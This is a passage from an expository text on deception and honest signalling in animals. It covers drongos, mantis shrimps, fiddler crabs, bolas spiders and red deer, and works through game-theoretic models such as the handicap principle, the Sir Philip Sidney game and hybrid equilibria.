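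Imitating a babbler worked no better on babblers than imitating a starling, though. This is puzzling because drongos that can imitate a species' alarm use it more often when robbing that species. Flower and colleagues suggest that starlings may be especially reliable callers, and that copying the victim's own alarm may be a good rule of thumb when the value of each call keeps changing.

The other experiment better explains why drongos have many calls. Each of 22 babblers heard three alarms, 20 minutes apart. Their responses became shorter when all three alarms were the same, but not when the third was of a different type, whether the change was from the drongo's own alarm to the starling imitation or the reverse. The babblers had learned to discount one call but not alarms in general.

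Wild drongos seem to exploit this. In 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target, drongos changed their call 74 percent of the time, and they were more likely to change it after a failure. The next theft was also more likely to succeed if the drongo had changed its call after failing. These last two results are weaker evidence than the playbacks, because they are observational and only just statistically significant (P = 0.039 and P = 0.045).

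Some researchers treat such flexible deception as evidence that an animal understands what others believe. Flower and colleagues are more cautious, because different species can produce similar behavior through different mechanisms. A drongo that repeats a call after success and tries another after failure would behave in much the same way. It would need to learn a repertoire of calls and remember recent results, but it wouldn't need to understand what a babbler thinks.

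A babbler that ignored every alarm would keep more of its food, but a predator might eventually kill it. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes an exchange in which babblers defend themselves better by heeding drongos' alarms but have to tolerate the false ones.

### Threats by soft-shelled mantis shrimps

Mantis shrimps of the genus *Gonodactylus* live in cavities and defend them with club-like limbs that can smash a crab's shell. Like other crustaceans, they molt. For four to ten days afterward, a mantis shrimp is too soft to injure a hard-shelled opponent, but it can still give its threat display, in which it leans out of the cavity and spreads its striking limbs.

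Mykietiak (2010), in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, summarizes an experiment that Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell published in 1983. They let a mantis shrimp settle in a cavity in a 30-centimeter arena and then added a hard-shelled intruder. Newly molted residents gave a threat display in 15 of 17 trials. Hard-shelled residents gave it in only 4 of 19 and tended to attack instead. If the intruder called the bluff, the newly molted resident always fled.

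The biologist Eldridge Adams later watched hundreds of confrontations in Panama. According to the University of Rochester, he found that both the strongest and the weakest animals threaten, and that the threats of newly molted ones often drive opponents away. Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons built a game-theoretic model in which some animals bluff and the system remains stable. Most biologists had expected bluffing within a species to be rare or impossible, because opponents would stop heeding threats. Adams compares the system to draw poker, where players know only the strength of their own hands and sometimes do best to raise with a weak one. An intruder that challenged every threat would expose the bluffs, but it would also take blows from the strongest residents.

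The bluff requires only a one-bit signal and very little cognition. The animal could bluff by following a fixed rule to display when soft and flee when challenged.

It is less clear whether the display misleads in Fallis and Lewis's sense. Suppose that one resident in ten is newly molted and that all residents display at the rates Steger and Caldwell found. A display then raises the probability that the resident is soft from 10 percent to about 32 percent. This moves an intruder facing a soft resident closer to the truth, but the intruder may still do best to leave, because about two-thirds of the residents that display could hurt it badly. On these figures, the bluff works because the intruder can't tell weak residents from the strong ones that also display. If strong residents display more often in the wild than they did in the arena, the display could also mislead in Fallis and Lewis's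 sense.

Threats also settle fewer contests than the bluffing experiments might suggest. In the size-matched contests that *Communication and Combat* describes, displays did not indicate how hard an animal could strike, and 33 of 34 contests involved striking. The opponents struck each other's armored tailplates, which let them assess each other's ability. A soft animal could not safely trade blows this way, so its threat has to deter the opponent before the first blow.

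### Regrown claws in fiddler crabs

A male fiddler crab has one very large claw, which he uses to attract females and to fight other males for burrows. Rivals assess each other's claws before they fight. Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2008) explain in *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success* that a male that loses his large claw grows another of similar length, but the replacement often has less muscle and a thinner shell. Other males can't tell original and regrown claws apart by sight. In 2000, Patricia Backwell and her colleagues described the regrown claw as a dishonest signal.

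Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, tested *Uca mjoebergi* crabs near Darwin, Australia. They had crabs pinch a force sensor, and they measured the force needed to pull each crab out of an artificial burrow by a thread glued to its shell. Original claws pinched harder than regrown claws of the same size. Among males with original claws, a larger claw also predicted a stronger pinch and a firmer hold on the burrow, even after correction for body size. For regrown claws, neither relationship was statistically significant. Males with original and regrown claws held on to the burrow equally well on average, so the evidence that a regrown claw misleads rivals is stronger for the pinch than for the hold.

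Lailvaux and colleagues also recorded the outcomes of fights between residents and males without a burrow:

| Resident's claw | Intruder's claw | Fights the resident won |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| Original | Regrown | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Regrown | Original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

Intruders with regrown claws did no worse than other intruders, but residents with regrown claws lost more often than other residents. This is probably because intruders can choose their opponents. An intruder tends to challenge a male whose claw is about the size of his own, so an intruder with a regrown claw probably has a larger body than the male he challenges. A resident has to face every challenger or lose his burrow, so he eventually meets one who exposes his bluff.

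Muramatsu and Koga's *Fighting with an unreliable weapon* describes 138 fights in another species, *Uca lactea*, in Japan. Males with regrown claws tended to pick opponents that were smaller and had their large claw on the opposite side, which makes it harder for the claws to lock together. Males with regrown claws acted aggressively at first but gave up if the fight escalated. They beat males with original claws in 41.7 percent of cases.

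Males with original claws favored opponents whose large claw was on the same side as their own, and they often kept fighting a male that looked stronger. They won 42.9 percent of fights against males with longer but regrown claws, and one of them evicted a resident whose claw was 42.7 percent longer than his.

A fiddler crab has less control over his signal than a drongo or a mantis shrimp. Claws vary in length, but each male has only one to show and can't stop showing it, so signaling with it requires no cognition. He chooses whom to challenge and when to retreat, though simple rules could govern both choices. A male that ignored claw size would keep fighting much stronger rivals and might lose his own claw.

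It is harder to show that regrown claws evolved to be long but weak because this fools rivals. Ribeiro, Farías and colleagues (2024) explain in *The influence of the post-autotomy regeneration of a sexual trait* that regrowth seems to restore the claw's length at the expense of the segment that holds the muscle. One would expect this if appearance mattered more than strength, but the claw also attracts females, so selection might favor length even if no rival were ever fooled.

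The evidence on females is mixed. In the South American species that Ribeiro and colleagues studied, males with the weaker type of claw had a mating disadvantage in dense populations but not in sparse ones. In *U. mjoebergi*, about 7 percent of males have regrown claws, yet none of the 84 mated males in earlier data had one. Clark and Backwell later found three mated males with regrown claws and concluded in *Male mating success in a fiddler crab* that these males had no mating disadvantage.

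### Bolas spiders and the scent of moths

An adult female bolas spider hunts by swinging a drop of glue on a thread at passing moths instead of building an ordinary web. She lures the moths within reach by releasing chemicals that imitate the scent of female moths. Stowe, Tumlinson and Heath, in *Chemical mimicry*, identified three compounds from moth sex pheromones in what hunting spiders emit. About 90 percent of the moths the spiders catch are males of the species whose scent they imitate, according to *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*. Eberhard (1977), in *Aggressive chemical mimicry by a bolas spider*, found that the spiders caught prey at a similar rate to a web-building spider of comparable size.

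The bolas spider *Mastophora hutchinsoni* attracts two moth species with completely different pheromones. The bristly cutworm flies early in the night, and *Tetanolita mynesalis* flies late. The cutworm scent makes the spider less attractive to the later moth, especially in larger amounts. In *Aggressive chemical mimicry of moth pheromones by a bolas spider*, Haynes, Gemeno and colleagues (2002) tested whether the spider switches from one scent to the other. They used artificial light to shift the moths' daily rhythms, so that each species flew outside its usual hours. The spiders still attracted both, which suggests that they produce both scents all night. But measurements showed that a spider emits less of the cutworm scent as the night goes on, which should make her more attractive to the later moth.

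The spider therefore sends two signals at once, each aimed at a different receiver, and adjusts the strength of one. She doesn't need to know which moth is nearby, because a fixed nightly schedule would produce the same change. In *Detection of prey by a spider that aggressively mimics pheromone blends*, Haynes, Yeargan and Gemeno report that a spider can release the scent before she has made her sticky drop, and starts to make one when she senses the wingbeats of an approaching moth. This response to wingbeats could also be a simple reflex.

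A male moth that ignored the scent would be safe from the spider but would rarely find a mate. *Photuris* fireflies exploit males of other species in the same way. No one has tested whether the moth expects to find a female at the end of the trail or simply follows the chemical.

### How common deceivers can become

Deception loses its effect when it becomes too common, because the response then stops paying. The standard illustration is a harmless insect that looks like a harmful one. Biologists call the harmful insect the model and the harmless one the mimic. Suppose that a predator loses 5 if it attacks a model, gains 1 if it eats a mimic, and gets 0 if it leaves both alone. If a share *m* of the insects with this appearance are mimics, an attack earns on average

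*m* × 1 − (1 − *m*) × 5 = 6*m* − 5.

This is negative when *m* is below 5/6, so the predator should avoid all of these insects even if there are almost five mimics for every model. More generally, if a predator loses *L* by attacking a model and gains *G* by eating a mimic, it does better to avoid both when the share of mimics is below *L* / (*L* + *G*).

| Cost of attacking a model | Gain from eating a mimic | Avoidance pays while the share of mimics is below |
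|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |

Deceivers can outnumber honest senders whenever attacking a model harms a predator more than eating a mimic benefits it. The last row might describe a starving predator, for which each meal is worth five times as much. It should start attacking when mimics make up only half of the insects it meets.

The same reasoning applies to alarm calls. Suppose a babbler that ignores a true alarm dies one time in fifty, and death is as bad as losing 1,000 meals. The babbler then loses the equivalent of 20 meals on average by ignoring a true alarm, but only one meal by fleeing from a false one. It should keep fleeing until more than 95 percent of alarms are false. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, likewise explain deceptive warning calls by the high risk of ignoring them.

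The limit on how common lures can be is much lower, because responding to a false signal does the receiver more harm than ignoring an honest one. If a male moth gains 1 by following a scent to a female and loses 5 by following it to a spider, he should follow scents only while fewer than one in six come from spiders. Predators that use lures therefore usually have to be rare compared with the females they imitate. They can be more common if they often miss, as *Photuris* females do, or if a male has few other chances to mate.

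These limits assume that the receiver responds to the true overall frequencies. Real animals often respond to recent experience, and the babblers in the playback experiment became less responsive after hearing the same alarm only a few times. This limits a sender with a single false signal more tightly than the long-run average would. A drongo can get around this limit by changing calls, because babblers that have learned to discount one call still respond to another. Flower and colleagues compare this tactic to that of parasites that change their surface proteins to evade the immune system. They doubt that it can work indefinitely, since targets might learn to discount a drongo's whole repertoire or to recognize individual birds.

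In some species the sender's body also limits how common deception can be. A mantis shrimp can bluff while its shell is soft, but only for a few days after each molt. The rest of the time it can back up its threats. Male fiddler crabs bluff with regrown claws, so the amount of bluffing depends on how often they lose a claw to a predator or in a fight. About 7 percent of the males near Darwin had regrown claws, but *Building a dishonest signal* gives a range of 10 to 45 percent across crab populations.

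Crabs should test their rivals more often where regrown claws are more common. In the Japanese study, 29 of the 139 males (21 percent) had regrown claws, and males with original claws often kept fighting rivals that looked stronger. That fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence because the comparison is between two species whose fights were recorded in different ways.

### The arms race between faking and discrimination

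Receivers can also respond to deception by becoming more selective about whose signals they trust. Siberian jays live in territorial groups and give warning calls when they see a perched predator. Neighbors sometimes intrude and give the same calls when no predator is present, to get at food. Cunha and Griesser played recordings of warning calls to breeding jays, which fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbor or a stranger. A dishonest neighbor can't overcome this by imitating the warning call more exactly, because the jays' response depends on who is calling. But the jays presumably also miss some honest warnings from their neighbors.

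A receiver that screens signals with an imperfect test can do worse than one that heeds them all, because it may reject honest signals too. Suppose that 30 percent of alarms are false, and that a test rejects 80 percent of the false ones but also 20 percent of the honest ones. If heeding an honest alarm gains a receiver 5 units and heeding a false one loses it 1, a receiver that heeds every alarm gains an average of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2 units per alarm, while one that applies the test gains 0.56 × 5 − 0.06 × 1 = 2.74.

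With a lure, the receiver gains 1 by responding to an honest signal and loses 5 by responding to a false one. It loses an average of 0.8 per signal if it responds to all of them, but gains 0.26 if it applies the test. If only 1 percent of the signals are false, however, it gains 0.94 by responding to all of them and 0.78 by applying the test. A rare predator can therefore go on deceiving its prey for a long time, because the prey would lose more by being selective than they lose to the predator.

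Looking like a dangerous animal doesn't always help a mimic. The African cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of drongos and resembles a hawk. *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* describes an experiment in which researchers placed models of both birds at drongo nests. The drongos attacked both in the same way, so the resemblance gave the cuckoo no advantage. The researchers suggest that the drongos may have been treating hawks as cuckoos. Mimicry works only if the receiver responds to the mimicked animal in a way that benefits the mimic.

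It can also be difficult to establish that a signal is deceptive. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that apparently false alarms became more frequent when competition for food was high, as one would expect if the monkeys were using them to get food. But the researchers had not compared the sound of these calls with that of other alarms or tested them with playbacks, and they acknowledge that the call might be a general sign of alertness or distress. They also found too little evidence to say whether other monkeys had developed defenses. The drongo study is more convincing because its experiments separated the effect of the call from everything else that happens during a theft.

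### Deception that benefits the receiver

In all these cases, the receiver loses something when the deception succeeds. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether animals also have an equivalent of white lies, misleading signals that persist because they help the receiver. Maynard Smith and Harper's definition of deception excludes such signals because it requires the receiver to be harmed. Birch argues that such definitions discourage biologists from looking for examples, and he offers an example from the pied babblers that drongos rob.

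Adult babblers make a purring call when they bring food to their nestlings. By 14 days old, the nestlings have learned to associate the call with food and beg when they hear it, especially if they are hungry. To show that the association is learned, Nichola Raihani and Amanda Ridley played recorded purrs whenever an adult brought food, and these nestlings learned it sooner. After the young leave the nest, adults also purr when they have no food. They do this to lead the young between feeding sites, and in the minutes after an alarm call, when the purring draws the young away from where the predator appeared.

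Birch calls this deception because it exploits the fledgling's response. A fledgling approaches a purring adult because approaching has brought it food in the past, not because it has learned that approaching helps it escape predators. Here the purr raises the probability of food when there is none. The adults' habit probably persists because it saves the fledglings' lives. Birch's definition requires that the sender exploit a response of this kind and that selection have maintained the sender's strategy because of that response. It doesn't require the receiver to lose or the sender to gain.

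The purr after an alarm also fits the definition of functional deception if we count benefits to relatives, since babblers live in family groups and an adult that saves a fledgling usually saves some of its own genes. Birch describes the purr as cooperative deception but says only that it may sometimes be altruistic. To be biologically altruistic, a behavior must reduce the sender's own survival or reproduction, so a parent that saves its offspring doesn't count. An adult that isn't the parent might attract the predator's attention by purring, but nobody has measured that risk.

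One could object that the purr simply means "come here". Birch accepts that a call between feeding sites might mean "food here" in a broad sense, but he thinks the call after an alarm is harder to explain that way. The playback experiment supports his account of how the young learn the response, but it doesn't rule out that babblers evolved to learn it so readily partly because approaching a purring adult also saved young birds from predators. If so, escaping predators would be part of the reason for the response, and the purr would not be deceptive by Birch's definition.

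Birch knows of no other convincing example in animals and suggests that the necessary conditions are rare. The sender has to know more than the receiver about both the situation and the best response for the receiver. Evolution or learning must have prepared the sender, but not the receiver, for that situation, and their interests must be similar enough for the sender to help. Adults and inexperienced young can meet these conditions, but Birch finds it hard to imagine any other animals that would.

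## What keeps signals honest when interests conflict

Animals keep responding to alarm calls and mating flashes because those that ignore an honest one may die or miss a mate. That explains how receivers can tolerate some deception, but not why enough signals stay honest to be worth heeding. In the hawk game where false alarms secure the food, every lookout gains by giving them, and once all lookouts do so, the forager has no reason to watch the lamp. *Communication and Common Interest* describes the result: "If no one is listening, there is no point in talking." Yet rivals signal to each other before they fight, and hungry chicks beg from parents that would rather save some of the food. So something must make faking unprofitable for many of the senders that could try it.

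### The handicap principle

The best-known answer is the biologist Amotz Zahavi's 1975 argument that signals are honest because they burden the signaler. His main example was the peacock's train, which he considered a handicap. A male that survives despite this handicap has shown his quality, so a female can choose him with confidence. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and later extended it to all communication, even between the cells of a body.

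*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) reports that early mathematical models did not support Zahavi's idea, partly because a female that chooses a burdened male passes the burden on to her offspring. Richard Dawkins objected that by the same logic selection should favor males with only one leg and one eye. In 1977 Zahavi added a different proposal, in which males adjust their displays to their condition and a display of a given size burdens a weak male more than a strong one.

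Alan Grafen turned this second proposal into a model in 1990 and persuaded most biologists that Zahavi had been right. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, set out his example, in which a male's fitness is

pʳ × qᵃ.

Here *a* is the size of his display, *q* is his quality (between 0 and 1), *p* is how strongly females respond to him and *r* is a constant. The first factor is his reproductive success and the second is his chance of survival, which falls as the display grows.

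If a male with a quality of 0.8 and a male with a quality of 0.5 each increase their display from 1 to 2, the better male's survival falls from 0.8 to 0.64, a loss of one-fifth, while the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a loss of half. If the larger display raises reproductive success by 50 percent, the better male's fitness is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and the other's by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The lower-quality male therefore does better to keep the smaller display, so females can judge the males' quality by their displays.

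Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap" and that honesty requires waste. Penn and Számadó accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. In the model, a weak male doesn't exaggerate because a larger display would harm him more than it would help him. This doesn't depend on whether a strong male's display harms him. Severe harm also wouldn't be enough by itself to keep displays honest. If a larger display halved every male's survival, strong and weak males would face the same choice, and females could learn nothing from the result. The economist Michael Spence had published nearly the same model for job applicants in 1973. If less able applicants find a degree harder to get, it can indicate ability even if students learn nothing useful while earning it.

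Some of this dispute is about terminology. Számadó and colleagues report that the biologist Jay Biernaskie and his colleagues consider the potential cost of faking to be the core of costly signaling theory, whatever the cost to honest senders. On that reading, the two camps agree about the mechanism. They still disagree about evidence. Many biologists have tested the handicap principle by measuring how much energy an animal puts into its signal, but if Penn and Számadó are right, such measurements can't show why the signal is honest.

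### A parent, a child and a gift

Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, devised in 1991, makes the argument easier to check. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, present it as a game between a parent and a child. The child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can beg or stay silent, and the parent then either gives it some food or keeps the food.

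In a simplified version where gains and losses are simply added together, suppose the food is worth 0.8 to a needy child and 0.3 to a healthy one, and the parent loses 0.25 by giving it away. Parent and child share half their genes, so each one's effect on the other counts for half as much in natural selection. A needy child's net gain from the food is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.675, and the parent's is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.15.

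| | Child's net gain from the food | Parent's net gain from giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Needy child | 0.675 | 0.15 |
| Healthy child | 0.175 | −0.10 |

The parent should feed only needy children, but a healthy child also benefits from food. If begging does the child no harm, both kinds of child will beg. If begging does harm the child, a healthy child will stay silent when the harm is above 0.175, and a needy child will still beg when it is below 0.675. Between those two values, begging is honest at equilibrium and the parent can rely on it.

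Quanta Magazine (2013) describes a 1997 result by the biologist Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues, who found that the cost needed to keep a signal honest can be so high that sender and receiver would both be better off if the signal had never evolved. In the version above, whether this happens depends on how many children are needy. If 60 percent are, honest begging at the lowest workable cost gives the average child 0.30 and the parent 0.0375, but if the parent fed every child without waiting for a signal, the average child would get 0.475 and the parent 0.05. If only 30 percent are needy, a parent without a signal would do best to feed no children, and both sides gain from honest begging.

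### Honest signals that cost nothing

If the food is instead worth only 0.15 to a healthy child and giving it up harms the parent by 0.35, a healthy child's net gain is 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.35 = −0.025, since the harm to its parent outweighs its own benefit. A needy child still gains 0.625. Begging is now honest even if it does the child no harm, and it would stay honest if it brought the child a reward of up to 0.025.

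Parent and child now agree that a healthy child should go without, so a defender of the handicap principle could fairly object that this example has removed the conflict, and nobody doubts that signals can require little sacrifice when the parties agree. But honest signals can also require no sacrifice in the original game, where parent and child disagree. Suppose that a healthy child that begs loses 0.2 because it gives up time it could have spent learning to fly, while a needy child is too weak to fly and loses nothing by begging. The healthy child would gain only 0.175 from the food, so it stays silent, and the needy child begs without loss. If calling also kept the needy child warm, an honest signal would benefit the sender even before the parent responded.

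In every version, begging is honest when needy children gain more from the food than they lose by begging, and healthy children lose more than they gain. How much honest children lose by begging doesn't determine whether begging is honest.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a general version for games in which a sender can ask for any amount of a resource. A trade-off, as they use the word, means that a sender can get more of one thing only by giving up some of another. Let B(z) be the benefit to the sender of receiving an amount z, and let h be the amount that the receiver would want to give if it knew the sender's quality. In the simpler case, where costs and benefits add up, they show that asking for h is the sender's best choice if signaling changes its payoff by

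T(z) = D − B′(h)(z − h) − [½B″(h) + ε](z − h)²,

where D can be any number and ε is any positive number. The two terms with derivatives cancel the slope and curvature of the benefit, so that near h the total payoff is B(h) + D − ε(z − h)². With ε equal to 2, a sender that asks for 0.1 too much loses 0.02. It loses the same 0.02 whether honest signaling costs it 0.3 (D = −0.3), costs nothing or earns it 0.3. Honest signals can also be free or beneficial in games where the components of fitness multiply, as they do in Grafen's.

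This result refutes the claim that honest signals have to be costly, but it shows only that honesty without cost is possible. Számadó and colleagues point out that a model of this kind can't predict whether evolution will reach an honest equilibrium or stop at a dishonest one. It also permits cases in which signal strength doesn't rise or fall steadily with quality, so receivers can't infer quality from the signal. They cite studies in which peacocks' trains did not hinder movement, and males with longer trains took off faster than males with shorter ones. These findings count against the idea that the train is a burden, but they don't show what keeps it honest.

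According to Számadó and colleagues, the trade-off theory also predicts deception wherever good and bad senders face the same trade-off. An edible butterfly can grow the warning colors of a toxic species if the pattern burdens both species equally. An animal close to death has little future to protect, so it may exaggerate its sexual displays. Many studies have found this exaggeration, but some have not.

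This safeguard needs only a one-bit channel, since the child either begs or stays silent. But begging must have different consequences for needy and healthy children, and adding more signals would not create that difference if every child could send them on the same terms.

### A test with human players

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two explanations on 196 students in Budapest. In each round the computer made some players senders and others receivers, and assigned each sender either high or low quality. A sender chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw the symbol decided whether to give the sender a prize. Every sender who got the prize earned 1,200 forints. A receiver earned 1,200 forints by giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. The game lasted 20 rounds, and players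 learned the result and changed roles after each one.

The game had nine versions. In three of them, both symbols cost the same. In another three, one symbol cost everyone 1,500 forints more than the other, so no one could profit by using it. In the last three, the same symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more but high-quality senders only 200 more. A low-quality sender who used it would lose 300 forints even if it won the prize, while a high-quality sender who won would gain 1,000. Within each set of three, high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the symbol, used it for free or received 100 forints for using it.

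| Extra cost of one symbol | Symbols that matched the sender's type | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for everyone | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low-quality senders, 200 for high-quality senders | 71% | 58% |

Honesty did not vary to a statistically significant degree with what high-quality senders paid. The rate was 60 percent when they paid for the symbol, 57 percent when the symbol was free and 59 percent when they received money for it. When the symbols cost the same, half the groups began to associate one symbol with high quality and the other half chose the opposite, much like the two hawk codes, but their receivers still did no better than chance.

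The experiment is strong evidence against the simple claim that cost alone makes a signal honest, but weaker evidence against Grafen's model, which also requires a higher cost for worse senders. The 100 forints that high-quality senders paid or received was only a twelfth of the prize, so the experiment provides little evidence about large costs. Players also took turns in every role, which may have made them more willing to be honest.

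Even under the best conditions, the receivers followed only about two-thirds of the symbols they saw and were right 58 percent of the time. If they had followed every symbol, they would have been right 71 percent of the time. A signal can therefore become fairly honest before its receivers have learned to trust it, which reduces the reward for honest senders.

### Common interest, punishment and reputation

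A signal can stay honest even if sending it costs every sender the same or nothing at all. The simplest reason is common interest. Economists call signals cheap talk if they cost nothing and nobody can check them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can be informative when sender and receiver have similar enough preferences. Relatedness is one source of common interest, both in families and in groups of evolving robots. When the parties' interests agree, the channel needs only enough signals to distinguish the situations that call for different actions. More signals let the sender convey finer distinctions, which the sender has no reason to misuse.

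When signalers and receivers have conflicting interests, receivers may be able to punish a false signal. Penn and Számadó describe a 1985 model by the biologist Magnus Enquist in which two animals competing for a resource can each send one of two free signals before they fight. One signal comes to mean "strong" and the other "weak". A weak animal that signals strength can scare off other weak animals, but it may have to fight a strong one.

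Suppose animals compete for a resource worth 10, and two weak animals that signal honestly each get it half the time. A weak animal that bluffs against an honest weak one always gets the resource, so it gains an extra 5 on average. Strong animals attack any rival that signals strength, so a weak animal that bluffs against a strong one suffers injuries worth 20, while an honest one would have walked away unharmed. If 30 percent of opponents are strong, bluffing changes a weak animal's average payoff by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5, so it does better by being honest. If only 10 percent are strong, bluffing raises its average payoff by 2.5. Bluffing and honesty do equally well when 20 percent of opponents are strong.

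Two signals are enough for honest communication when interests conflict, and neither takes any effort to send. The safeguard depends on the receiver being able to reach the sender after the signal, test it and hurt it. A soft-shelled mantis shrimp that bluffs risks being attacked while it is vulnerable. A sender that never has to face its receivers could bluff freely, however many signals it had.

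Reputation can keep signals honest without fighting. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) analyzes a model in which signals that take little effort to produce evolve despite a conflict of interest, as long as the same individuals interact repeatedly. In the hawk game, suppose a forager trusts the lamp until it catches the lookout in a false alarm, then ignores the lamp and keeps feeding. The false alarm earns the lookout 2 instead of 1, a one-time gain of 1. Afterward, the lookout averages only 0.5 per round, because the forager feeds even when a hawk is near. An honest lookout averages 1, so the false alarm loses the lookout 0.5 in each later round. The lookout should therefore stay honest if it expects more than two further rounds with this forager.

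The forager needs to find out afterward whether there was a hawk and recognize the lookout when they meet again. A one-bit lamp can't identify the sender, so a receiver needs five more bits to tell 32 lookouts apart, though these can come from a voice or a place instead of the signal itself. Siberian jays have this sort of information, since they respond more strongly to former members of their group than to neighbors. A larger repertoire can weaken the safeguard. Drongos, for example, switch calls to fool babblers again. If the babblers kept track of the caller instead of the call, the extra calls would help the drongos much less.

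### The red deer's roar

Some signals seem to be honest because the sender can't produce false ones. An index is a signal that is hard to fake because it is physically tied to what it indicates. Red deer roars are a good test of this idea because a stag can alter the feature of his roar that reflects his size.

*Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0)* explains that a roar forms in two steps. The vocal folds in the larynx vibrate to produce a sound, and the air passages above them then strengthen some of its frequencies, which are called formants. Formants lie closer together in a longer vocal tract. In a simple tube closed at one end, the spacing is the speed of sound divided by twice the tube's length. At 350 meters per second, formants are 350 hertz apart in a 50-centimeter tube and 250 hertz apart in a 70-centimeter tube. Larger mammals generally have longer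 vocal tracts, and the review *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* concludes that formants are among the most reliable acoustic predictors of an animal's size, even after allowing for sex and age.

The biologists Tecumseh Fitch and David Reby found that a stag's larynx sits low in his throat and that he pulls it further down toward the breastbone as he roars. This lengthens his vocal tract and makes him sound larger. Fallow deer do the same. According to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*, fallow bucks lengthen their vocal tracts by an average of 52 percent with each groan. In a simple tube, that would reduce the spacing of the formants by about a third.

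But the larynx can move only so far. Suppose two stags have vocal tracts of 50 and 60 centimeters at rest, and each can lengthen his by half. The smaller stag can reach 75 centimeters and sound larger than his rival does at rest, but the rival can reach 90, so a receiver that compares them at full stretch will still rank them correctly. *Roaring High and Low* reports that in Scottish red deer, the closest formant spacing a stag can achieve is an honest indicator of his body size. Playback experiments have shown that deer of both sexes respond to this spacing and that females prefer the roars of apparently larger males.

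Lowering the larynx may well have misled receivers when only some stags could do it. Once all stags do it, the deeper roars can no longer fool receivers that have adapted to them, although every stag sounds larger than his resting anatomy would suggest.

Számadó and colleagues doubt that anatomy is the whole explanation. They argue that no one has tested the supposed physical limits, and that it is hard to tell whether a small stag cannot roar more deeply or would lose by doing so, for example if larger rivals then challenged him. A physical limit also leaves open why selection has not removed it, especially since selection has apparently moved the deer's larynx before. The roar is therefore better evidence that a signal can stay reliable under pressure to exaggerate than that it is impossible to fake. In fiddler crabs, the physical link between claw length and strength has partly failed,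 because a male that regrows a claw can recover its length without recovering its strength.

An index must be physically tied to the property it signals, but it doesn't need to carry much information. For example, a single note that only large stags could reach would be a one-bit index of size. If stags instead signaled their size by lighting one of two lamps, a small stag could light either one. Adding more lamps would let him claim a more specific size, but wouldn't make the claim more reliable. Carrying more information makes an index more precise only if the signal remains physically tied to size.

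### Signals that are only partly honest

Some communication can survive even when none of these safeguards works perfectly. In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger (2013) proposed that many signals are partly honest, carrying some information but costing too little to deter every cheat.

In the first version of the parent-and-child game, suppose a quarter of the children are needy and begging lowers a child's payoff by 0.07, well below the 0.175 needed to keep healthy children silent. If only needy children beg, parents should feed every child that begs, but then healthy children should start to beg too. Once all children beg, parents should feed none of them, and begging benefits no one. When few healthy children beg, parents again do better by feeding any child that begs.

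At the balance point, which Kane and Zollman call a hybrid equilibrium, all of the needy children and half of the healthy ones beg. Out of 200 children, 50 needy and 75 healthy ones beg, so 40 percent of those that beg are needy. A parent gains 0.15 by feeding a needy child and loses 0.10 by feeding a healthy one, so at these proportions the gains and losses cancel. If parents feed 40 percent of the children that beg, a healthy child's expected gain is 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.07, which equals what it loses by begging.

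When a healthy child begs, the parent's probability that it is healthy falls from 75 to 60 percent, so the signal is misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test. Selection keeps this signal at a particular frequency, unlike the misleading signals in their Game 1. If fewer healthy children begged, parents would feed beggars more often and faking would become worthwhile again. In Kane and Zollman's analysis, populations that contain only the strategies used at this equilibrium circle around it without settling, so honesty can rise and fall even if the environment stays the same.

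A needy child gains 0.4 × 0.675 − 0.07 = 0.20 on average from begging, but the parent gains nothing by listening, because it breaks even on the children that beg and would have kept the food without any signal. If half of what begging takes from its children is counted, the parent loses about 0.02. Quanta Magazine presents partial honesty as a solution when a costly signal can leave both sides worse off. In this example, however, the parent would do better with full honesty. If begging took 0.175 from each child that begged and only needy children begged, the parent would be about 0.02 better off than without any signal.

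Kane and Zollman also tested which outcomes were likely to evolve. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which fully honest signaling was possible and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In almost half of the games, very few starting points led to honesty. Hybrid equilibria evolved more often in a comparable set of games whose signals reduced the sender's fitness less. In another test, children could choose between a signal that reduced their fitness enough to support full honesty and one that did not. The hybrid was likelier than full honesty in the vast majority of these games, but it was also hard to reach when the weaker signal barely reduced fitness.

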